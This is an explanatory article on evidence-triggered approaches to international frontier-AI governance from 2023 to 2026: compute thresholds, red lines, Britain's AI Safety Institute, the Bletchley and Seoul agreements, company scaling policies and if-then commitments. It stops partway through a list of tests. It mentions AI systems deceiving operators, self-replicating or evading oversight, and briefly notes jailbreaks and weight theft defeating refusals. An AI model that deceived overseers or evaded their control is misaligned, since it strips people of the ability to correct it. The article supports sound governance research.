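# Evidence-triggered positions on international AI governance, 2023–2026

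## What an evidence-triggered position is

International AI governance is the agreements, institutions and shared rules through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the chance that such models could help people build weapons, carry out large cyberattacks or escape human control. Supporters of an evidence-triggered position want governments to build the capacity for testing, oversight and agreement now, and to impose binding limits on developers once agreed evidence of danger appears. Scientists, campaigners and people close to the AI companies have proposed quite different versions of this position since 2023.

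On one side of them are people who want development to stop first. More than 31,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March that asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, which would take effect without waiting for a trigger. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research, or for a ban on systems already on the market. The letter places the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of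 September 2025 goes further and asks for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. People in this camp would use evidence to decide when to end a halt, whereas those who hold the evidence-triggered position would use it to decide when to begin one.

The United States government under Donald Trump holds the opposite view. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy told delegates in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Kratsios argued that a focus on speculative risks protects incumbent firms and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy, and that controls adopted in the name of safety make tyranny more likely. He cited nuclear power as a warning, because its promise went unrealised for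 decades. He does support domestic rules for particular sectors and uses. He also doubts the danger itself, and has called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research centre. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), though he added that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. A day earlier, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

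People in the middle agree with one side that binding international limits may become necessary, and with the other that models that have shown no sign of danger should not be burdened. The Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, explained in a 2024 primer why this can work as a compromise. Two people may disagree about whether a dangerous ability will arrive next year or never, and still agree on what should happen if it does. The bargain can appeal both to the worried person, who expects it to bring protections soon, and to the sceptic, who expects to pay for little more than some tests. But it depends on both of them accepting the same test, which is much of the difficulty.

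Anyone who designs a scheme of this kind has to answer five questions:

1. What counts as evidence of danger?
2. Who judges it?
3. What response follows?
4. Do the parties fix that response in advance, or choose it once they have seen the evidence?
5. What do they build beforehand?

### Evidence and its judges

The evidence is usually an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, especially anything dangerous. Testers check whether the model can carry out cyberattacks, deceive people, help someone acquire weapons, or copy itself and spread.

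*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten of proposals for treaties and other agreements, found that the science of such tests is immature. Results can shift considerably when a tester rewords a prompt, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. A model that looks harmless may prove more capable with other prompts or extra tools. Tests can also overstate the danger, since a model that answers biology questions well may be no use to an amateur working in a laboratory. The British government's testing institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

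Thorough testing of every model would cost too much, so most proposals begin with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which rules apply, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models with systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting duties at 10²⁶. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed mostly start lower, between 10²¹ and 10²⁵. Regulators like the measure because computation needs chips, which they can count and trace to a small number of suppliers. But it is a crude guide to danger, because the tendency of more computation to bring more capability is only an observed pattern, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount of computation that a given ability requires. Crossing a compute threshold is therefore no evidence that a model is dangerous,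 but authorities can use the threshold to decide which models to examine.

Examiners then need to know what to look for and at what level it should worry them. A red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system may have or show. The best-known set is in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which scientists agreed in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of expert meetings. According to a note in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the lines rule out systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, and systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.

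An early-warning threshold is a level of capability set below a red line, so that the people in charge have notice before a model reaches the red line. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, from Tech Policy Press, recounts an example from 2025. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, the document that describes the model and its test results, Google stated that performance on cyberattack tasks had passed its early-warning alert threshold. The alert meant that the model was close to the level Google feared, not that it had reached it.

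Somebody has to judge these results, and every candidate has a drawback. Developers know their own models best and can often get more out of them in a test, but they have a financial interest in a lenient verdict. Private auditors are more independent, but developers may hesitate to give them deep access to a valuable system. For the gravest risks, some researchers therefore prefer public bodies whose staff hold security clearances. An AI safety institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models, is such a body. Britain has one, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By early 2025 the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada also had such institutes or similar bodies. China had no official national institute, but five existing institutions shared comparable work.

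Who runs the test and who sets the pass mark are separate questions. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set the pass mark alone.

### From a bad result to a response

A worrying result can lead to closer examination, extra protections, a ban on release, or a pause in development, and some of these responses are far more burdensome than others. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* wanted a separate threshold for each purpose, with its own measure. This seems sensible, because a weak signal can justify another month of testing, but hardly anyone would accept it as grounds for stopping a company's main product.

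One demanding response is to ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Regulators of other hazardous industries already ask for quantified arguments of this sort. The developer names the hazards, works out how each could lead to harm, and shows that its protections keep the risk below a limit set by the regulator. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a later meeting in Venice, called for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community for any model whose capabilities exceed early-warning thresholds. Models below those thresholds would need only limited testing.

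A safety case also moves the burden of proof. Authorities must find signs of danger in systems below the threshold, but once a system crosses it, the developer must show that the system is safe, much as the signatories of the 2023 open letter demanded for all powerful systems. The middle position can therefore become quite strict once triggered, and two people who hold it may want very different policies depending on where they set the trigger.

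### One test under two rules

People who hold evidence-triggered positions differ most sharply on whether to fix the response in advance. Under the evidence-first approach, governments gather evidence now and decide on rules later. Under an if-then commitment, a developer or a government promises that if a model has capability X, development or release will be delayed until protections Y are in place.

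Suppose a company has trained a new model, and nobody knows whether it could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. A safety institute decides to test it. The institute can't run the ideal experiment, which would involve real weapons, so it might give volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. It would then compare the volunteers who had the model's help with those who did not. Suppose those with the model's help do much better.

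Under the evidence-first approach, roughly the course Britain took after its 2023 summit, the institute passes the finding to ministers and to the company. A debate then begins over how reliable the result is, which protections would be enough, and whether the company should hold back the release in the meantime. Because nobody has promised anything, any outcome is possible, including no action.

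Under an if-then commitment, that debate has already taken place. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives a worked example of a tripwire capability, the specific ability that triggers the "then" part. In the example, a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The developer of such a model may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from extracting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Until it can meet both conditions, the developer should neither release the model nor keep it.

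Practical tests are easier than building a weapon, so a model that does well on them may still lack the tripwire capability. The primer addresses this with a buffer, which means protections can start when tests suggest that the capability is near.

A tripwire also differs from a red line. A model with a tripwire capability may remain in use if the protections are in place, but crossing a red line is unacceptable whatever the protections.

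The institute, the volunteers and the result could be the same under both rules, and only what happened afterwards would differ. The main argument for settling the response early is that it gives companies time to start the security work before it is needed and spares ministers from inventing a policy in the middle of an alarm. The argument for leaving it open is that the people who write a commitment may guess wrong, while an evidence-first government can respond to what it finds. The primer itself acknowledges that many current tests and protections could look misguided after another year or two of learning, and that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of yet.

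An if-then commitment still requires judgement. It shifts the dispute from what to do to whether the model has crossed the threshold, and a company with a product to sell has a strong incentive to argue that it hasn't. A response fixed in advance also need not be legally binding. A company can commit to one voluntarily and later change its policy. A government with strong legal powers, meanwhile, may have made no commitment about when it will use them.

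### Preparing and waiting

Most holders of this position would say that they are preparing, though critics often shorten it to "wait for evidence". The scientists at Venice wrote that "we must prepare" for catastrophic risks that could arrive at any time, and they wanted states to agree on technical and institutional measures regardless of how soon advanced AI develops. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, a summary of the same meeting, also emphasizes preparation.

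The criticism applies more strongly to a thin version of the evidence-first approach, in which governments test a few models, build little else and leave every decision for later. Some governments do just ask for time. According to the French digital minister, as reported by UA.News in *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), the United States declined in autumn 2026 to join the other six G7 countries in a statement on a French plan for a joint model-testing group, and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. A White House official objected that the plan was vague and would create needless bureaucracy. The United States therefore put off part of the shared testing capacity that the evidence-triggered position requires from the start.

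Holders of this position want more than testing laboratories in place beforehand. They also want registers of advanced models, channels for reporting incidents, contingency plans, and methods for states to check one another's claims. Some of these would produce the evidence for a later decision. Scholefield and colleagues, who propose a treaty that would let safety institutes pause dangerous projects, regard incident reporting as crucial because they suspect that the public and politicians may respond only to concrete harm.

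Other parts take a long time to develop. Devices that would let inspectors track AI chips and check how they are used still need research, and chips already in use might need to be refitted or replaced. If a government began this work only after a bad test result, it could have a treaty ready to sign before it had any way to check whether others were complying.

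## Britain puts measurement before regulation, 2023–2024

The British government was the first to set up a public body for this kind of preparation, and its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made clear at the outset that laws would come later. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted a summit on AI safety (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He called this a point of principle, because Britain believes in encouraging innovation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

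Sunak warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely and extreme case, humanity could lose control of it. His government had just published its own analysis of the risks. Developers were the only people testing the safety of their models, and they were competing to build the best ones quickest, so he thought it unwise to rely on them "marking their own homework". He wanted the government to learn to do the testing. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he announced that Britain would now establish the world's first AI Safety Institute.

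British politicians had for years favoured studying AI before regulating it. A House of Commons committee took that view in 2016, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, a government white paper still called it premature to regulate large language models specifically. That year, ministers began to pay for the study themselves. They announced the taskforce in the spring, largely to build British capabilities and speed adoption. They then turned it towards safety under Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause.

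Some experts thought Sunak exaggerated how little was known about AI. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called his view "overly bleak" and pointed to research that already explained how AI works and mapped its greatest social and ethical risks. This is a good argument about harms such as biased decisions, which researchers had long studied. It is weaker for weapons and loss of control, where the evidence in 2023 was thin. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper the UK government issued that week, made a case for more research into these risks.

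### What the states agreed at Bletchley

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. When some members of Sunak's party objected to inviting China, he replied that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China attended and agreed a common text with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. According to Ritchie and colleagues, this was the first joint commitment on AI's global risks signed by all the leading AI nations.

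In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries recognise a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They worry especially about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They plan to identify the risks that concern them all and build a shared, evidence-based understanding of them, updated as capabilities increase. Each country will also build its own risk-based policies, which may differ with national circumstances and law. This national work includes more transparency from developers, measures for evaluating models, tools for safety testing, and expertise within government. The countries also resolve to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024.

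The signatories' strongest promise of action is to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". None of them committed to regulate, delay or stop anything, and the text sets no capability level at which they would. The Declaration therefore includes a good deal on what to build beforehand but almost nothing on what should follow a bad result.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union went further and agreed with leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, to work together on testing the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the agreement, including plans for tests before and after release for harmful capabilities that bear on national security, public safety and society. Governments would plan to share the results, where safe, with other countries where the model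 would be available, and would work towards common methods. Again, the participants did not specify how they would respond to a bad result. China, which had agreed to the Declaration, is not listed among these governments. Its absence matters for any later international trigger because countries would have to accept one another's test results before they could act on them together.

Several people at the summit wanted more. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists their ideas, which the participants agreed to take up again at later summits in South Korea and France. One was to eventually turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Another was for governments to presume models dangerous until their developers proved them safe. This could apply to all current models or only to those above certain capability thresholds. A model that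 reached a threshold would then have to be proved safe before release, which came close to an if-then commitment by governments. Others suggested standards for how often a system might fail or surprise its users, with measurements that anyone could reproduce.

The participants agreed that future decisions on AI safety "must be underpinned by appropriate evidence", which they thought necessary for public trust. They also discussed the safety policies that seven companies had published at the government's request, including plans to manage risk as their models grew more capable.

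### An institute without a veto

The institute opened during the summit as a continuation of the taskforce. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, says its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advances quickly or unexpectedly. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote that the institute's work would move discussion away from the speculative and philosophical, and further towards the "scientific and empirical".

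She also wrote of AI, "We are not waiting to react to its impacts", and said ministers were choosing to shape its development in advance. This fairly described the testing effort, because the institute started with a research team, a budget and promises of access to the companies' models. It fits binding rules less well, because Sunak had publicly put them off a week earlier.

The institute began with three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and helping companies, governments, academics and the public share information. The research included work on evaluation methods, because testers can underestimate what a system can do, and on tools that a future regulator might need, such as ways to check whether a developer was complying with the rules. The UK government noted that competition law and commercial secrecy restrict what companies can tell one another,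 and it hoped the institute could act as a trusted intermediary for voluntary exchanges.

Ministers had a reasonable case for testing models themselves. Most evaluations of the leading systems took place inside the companies that built them, no common standard existed, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The early evaluations would probably cover four areas:

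- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a system could help malicious people with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, large-scale disinformation or acquiring weapons.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, bias, and damage to democracy. Some of this work would use incident reports and data on how people used a system after its release.
- **System safety and security:** how well a system's safeguards hold up when testers attack them. The government acknowledged that existing safeguards could not stop a determined person from misusing a system.
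- **Loss of control:** whether a system can deceive its operators, copy itself autonomously, or adapt when people try to intervene. Testers might also track the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

According to the founding paper, the institute is not a regulator and does not determine regulation. It will not declare any system safe and is not responsible for release decisions. Under the paper's definition, an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for putting a system on the market. The government expected evaluations to provide early warning of some of the most concerning risks, but it set no threshold for issuing a warning.

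This caution came partly from the immaturity of the tests, which cannot show that a system is safe. But the decision to attach no consequences to findings of dangerous abilities was political, because the chance that testers missed something is only a reason to doubt good results.

The government funded the work and promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show a continued need. Ritchie and colleagues report that the initial £100 million greatly exceeded what the European Union and the United States gave their equivalents. They quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had expected a government testing body to go badly wrong and instead found one that "moves as quickly as a tech startup". Clark's praise is good evidence that the institute could test quickly, but it is little help in judging whether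 developers changed anything as a result.

### A scientific report and a proposed panel

Sunak also wanted countries to agree on what the evidence showed. In his speech he proposed a global panel of experts to report on the state of AI science, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support such a report, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it.

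The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms for a report on AI. Leading academics would write it, advised by a panel representing the countries at the summit and other partners, and Britain would provide the secretariat. The academics would summarise the best existing research rather than produce their own, and would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The first edition came out before the Seoul summit of May 2024. Its advisory panel included representatives of 30 nations, the United Nations and the European Union, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*.

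Leaving out recommendations probably made it easier for China, the United States and the Europeans to support the same document. It also let governments accept every finding and still disagree entirely about what to do, or about how strong the evidence had to be before they acted. Later editions called this difficulty the evidence dilemma.

A group with close ties to industry and government had proposed something more permanent the day after Sunak's speech. The Carnegie Endowment published the *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* by Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) on 27 October. It has seven authors:

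- Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president at the time
- Ian Bremmer, a political scientist and consultant
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute
- Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat
- Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic

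They too were inspired by the IPCC. Their panel would regularly and independently assess what AI systems could do, what risks they posed, and when they might reach further milestones. It would have its own secure funding and would help produce agreed measurements where none existed. To persuade companies to share detailed information, it would protect their intellectual property. It would not take on any power to regulate or make policy, and would begin as a "purely fact-finding exercise".

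Two of the authors ran companies whose models such a panel would assess, so they had an obvious interest in a body that could not regulate them. The restriction is still defensible. Governments would be more likely to trust scientists who had no power over their industries, and any shared trigger would need an agreed set of measurements. The panel would have gone further towards supplying those measurements than Bengio's group, whose remit was to review existing research. Neither body would have had any say in the response to a bad result.

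### The conditions for binding rules

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that the British government would publish "tests" for deciding when to pass new AI laws. UKTN, one of several outlets that picked up the story, wrote in *UK to publish tests to determine AI legislation* (2024) that the results could prompt legal intervention. Tech Monitor listed two of the scenarios under consideration: major developers failing to keep their safety commitments, and the institute failing to identify risks in a system that then spread after its release. When a member of the House of Lords asked how ministers would choose the criteria, the government answered, in a reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that it was willing to legislate but had to "understand the issues first". It named no criteria and referred the questioner to its forthcoming response to the white paper consultation.

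That response, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), appeared on 6 February. Ministers now accepted that every country would eventually want binding requirements on the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. They thought the time would come once "understanding of risk has matured", and they described what would have to be true before Britain legislated:

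1. Existing protections were no longer adequate.
2. The government had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
3. It was not sufficiently confident that all the relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
4. Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively.
5. It was confident that binding measures would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

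None of these conditions contains a number, a named test or a date, and the government would decide for itself whether they had been met. If the institute had found that a model could guide an amateur through making a weapon, the finding would have been evidence for the first condition, but it would not have settled whether any of the conditions had been met.

The second and fifth conditions concern the remedy, and they are where the British approach differs most from an if-then commitment. Such a commitment requires a developer to delay when it lacks adequate protections. Under the British conditions, a government that saw a grave danger but knew of no well-targeted remedy would have had a reason not to legislate.

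The UK government proposed measurable thresholds for deciding which developers any future rules would cover. These would combine the amount of computation used in training with results on capability tests in risky areas, and would change as the technology advanced. The government left the question of when to intervene for further consultation, along with two others that an if-then commitment would have to answer: at what stage it might be necessary to pause a model's development, and whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on open release. Ministers planned to consult experts in the summer and publish an update by the end of the year, but Sunak lost a general election in July.

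The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a group of MPs, had noticed the gap before then. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a report of 28 May 2024, it asked for the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate, including which indicators of model performance or amounts of computing power the government would consider, as Computer Weekly reported. The committee also recommended that the next government tell Parliament every quarter whether those criteria had been met, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. This would have given Britain a public trigger for starting work on a law, while leaving the law's contents open.

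### Why ministers held back, and whether testing was enough

Ministers most often gave uncertainty as their reason for not legislating yet. They argued that a law passed too early might miss the real risks or soon go out of date. At the end of the Bletchley summit, Sunak told reporters that even the people developing AI were "constantly surprised by what it can do", according to Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak*.

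Sunak also wanted economic growth. Britain's official forecaster had described weak productivity and stagnant business investment, and he looked to technology and deregulation to improve both. He presented safety as part of the same plan, telling his audience at the Royal Society that leadership in safe AI would attract new jobs and investment.

A third consideration was Britain's limited influence. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain has neither America's direct influence over the AI industry nor the European Union's market power. It also cannot match China's economic weight. It could offer a place to meet, a competent testing team and the early access that companies had granted it. Strict national rules might have put that access at risk, though relying on it also had drawbacks. By February 2024, Politico thought the European Union and the United States had overtaken Britain in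 the push to regulate AI, according to *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024, China Daily).

One objection is that testing commits nobody to anything without an agreed response to the results. Labour, then the main opposition party, called for binding rules as soon as the summit ended, and its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, mocked Sunak as an "inaction man". Three months later the companies were asking how long testing would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to the Financial Times report that Gale summarises. People close to them pointed out that no law required the companies to change or delay a product because of the results.

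Hogarth replied that the companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release and that the institute was putting this into practice. A government spokesperson added that where testers found risks, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". Neither explained what would happen if a company refused. The UK government had admitted that week that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage if more firms built highly capable systems.

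Sunak's own answer at Bletchley was better. He said that legislation takes time, while voluntary testing could start at once. He conceded that "binding requirements will likely be necessary" (Guernsey Press, 2023), but he wanted to base them on empirical evidence from the institute's tests. This is a convincing argument for starting with voluntary tests. The institute was already testing models by February 2024, and Parliament could hardly have passed a law and set up a regulator in those three months.

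The slowness of legislation also counts against him. A critic quoted in Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) noted that a law takes a year or longer, about the time in which ChatGPT and similar systems had gone from a research niche to record-breaking adoption. A government that starts drafting only after an alarming result may therefore have no law until developers have moved on to more capable models. Politico itself thought that waiting might not be the worst approach, since Britain could watch how the European Union fared with its own rules. Waiting might well lead to a better law, though it would not bring one any sooner. Even a government that is unsure of the details can take powers in advance and decide later how to use them.

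The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted reports in April 2024 that officials had begun to draft AI legislation, and speculation that it might make the voluntary safety tests compulsory. Labour won the July election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme but did not commit to a bill in that session, and had not passed one a year later. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that it may have feared losing investment, particularly from the United States. Kyle, by then the minister responsible, said that Britain had to show "a bit of sense of humility" towards companies that were outspending the entire British state on innovation.

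## If-then commitments, from company policies to the Carnegie paper, 2023–2024

While British ministers put off deciding what should happen after a bad test result, some AI companies had begun to decide for themselves. Anthropic announced a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind had added a Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024. All three are frontier safety policies, which are published rules for what a company will do when its models reach stated levels of danger. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, found considerable overlap between them, but they differ greatly in how firmly they commit the company to act when a trigger is met.

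### What the first policies promised

Anthropic defined a series of AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous organisms. Each higher level covers more dangerous abilities and requires stricter protections. The third applies to a model that would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. For such a model, Anthropic promised strong defences against misuse. It also promised to guard the weights well enough that criminals would probably fail to steal them and a state would succeed only at significant expense. The company said it would pause training or delay release if it became able to build more powerful models before it could meet the requirements of their level.

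OpenAI graded its models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could release a model only if the model scored medium or below with its protections in place, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

Google DeepMind described "critical capability levels" and listed possible protections, but did not say which protections went with which level. It would decide case by case and planned to match them in a later version. If a model reached a level before suitable protections were ready, the company would pause release or development, or add procedures such as more precise early-warning tests. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the other two policies did specify which protections each level required. Because Google had fixed its tripwires but left much of the response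 open, its first framework was closer to the evidence-first approach.

OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to tell their boards about test results and to bring in outside auditors. But the companies had written the rules, would run most of the tests, and could change the policies, which they described as early versions.

### Scientists ask for automatic triggers

The term "if-then commitment" seems to come from academics. Karnofsky credits it to an earlier paper, most likely *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, published in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. Its 24 authors included Andrew Yao and two colleagues from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They asked the major AI companies to state promptly which safety measures each would take if it found particular red-line capabilities in its systems.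 They wanted these commitments to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny, and meant them only as a stopgap until regulation was ready.

*Science* published a revised version, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues' *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024. It kept the request to companies and added a stronger proposal for governments to adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Requirements would be strict if AI advanced quickly and would relax if progress slowed. The authors chose this design partly for political reasons. Governments had to prepare for sudden breakthroughs, and they needed measures that people could support despite disagreeing about how soon advanced AI would arrive.

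Besides automatic triggers, Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require registration of frontier systems, incident reporting, and deep access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development. Developers would have to make a safety case for their frontier models. Bengio and colleagues thought sceptics could accept this too, because it is easy to show that a model is safe if it can do little. They also wanted governments to immediately build the powers to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to halt it in response to worrying capabilities until adequate protections existed.

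They wrote that anyone who relies on a model staying below a red line needs a large safety margin, because tests cannot reliably rule out a dangerous capability. Karnofsky later included such a margin in his example.

### Sixteen companies and 27 countries in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the day after the Science paper appeared, Britain and South Korea opened a second AI summit in Seoul with a set of company promises. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories, including the large American developers, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The frameworks would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company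 reduced them. If no protections could keep a risk below the threshold, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This was an if-then commitment in outline, and far more companies had accepted it than had written their own. It left most of the content to each signatory, which would choose its own thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate, and would itself assess whether the remaining risk was low enough to continue. Each company did have to explain how it had chosen the thresholds and give examples of intolerable risks. In a comment that the UK government published with the announcement, Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier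 AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union then agreed to work on shared thresholds. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to identify, with companies, researchers and civil society, the point at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate protections. They said a model could reach that point if it were able to meaningfully help people outside government acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the summit in France.

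In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, technology secretary Michelle Donelan said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, and countries would set the thresholds at which risks become severe. Governments had thus taken on only the "if" of an if-then commitment, since the ministers did not agree on what any of them would do about a model that crossed a shared threshold, or about a company that released one anyway.

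China sent representatives to the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement (MLex, 2024). Zhipu.ai had promised to set thresholds for its own models, but its government stayed outside the effort to agree on common ones.

### An adviser for a would-be attacker

The Seoul texts contain no worked example of a threshold and the protections it would require. Karnofsky supplied one in the Carnegie primer, published on 13 September 2024 while he was a visiting scholar at Carnegie's California centre. In 2023 he had worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to define responsible scaling policies and argue for them publicly, and he had since privately encouraged companies to adopt such commitments.

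In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a follow-up of 10 December, Karnofsky (2024) disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He thought companies should go first, but he also wrote that developers should eventually face stricter regulation than they would choose, although someone with these ties might be expected to favour rules that companies write for themselves and that leave current models alone. The proposal is his own, since Carnegie takes no institutional position on public policy, but the institute's president had publicly welcomed the Seoul commitments.

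Karnofsky's example in the Carnegie Endowment primer starts with a hypothesis about chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, and very few of those would want to. An expert might be able to guide a novice remotely, through messages and pictures, and a sufficiently capable AI model could take the expert's place for anyone with access to it. Karnofsky presents this as a risk that still needs testing. He notes that it depends on more than AI, because tighter controls on key materials could make such weapons infeasible to produce even with expert advice. He thought the best models of 2024 were not close to the tripwire.

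A model crosses the tripwire if its help would give a malicious novice a better than 10 per cent chance of success. Its developer must then meet two conditions, one concerning the model's users and the other concerning people who might steal it.

First, the protections must reliably stop even a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. In 2024, training a model to refuse dangerous requests was not enough, because people could "jailbreak" it, using certain patterns of dialogue to make it break its rules. Nobody knew how to prevent this without making the model refuse almost everything. Developers could also use AI to monitor requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, should try to defeat the protections and approve them only if it fails.

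The second condition is that terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. Someone who has the weights can undo the refusal training, so a model that resisted every jailbreak would still be dangerous if it leaked. Good security depends on many practices, and a weakness in any one of them can defeat it. Karnofsky refers developers, as a starting point, to RAND Corporation guidelines on the protection needed against different kinds of attacker.

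### From an ideal experiment to a quiz

A developer also has to find out whether its model has the capability. The Carnegie Endowment primer sets out a ladder of tests, from the most informative to the most practical:

1. **The ideal experiment.** Determined people without expertise try to produce and release an actual weapon. Some have the AI model and others have only ordinary sources such as textbooks and search engines. Nobody could run this experiment, but it defines what the other tests are trying to estimate.
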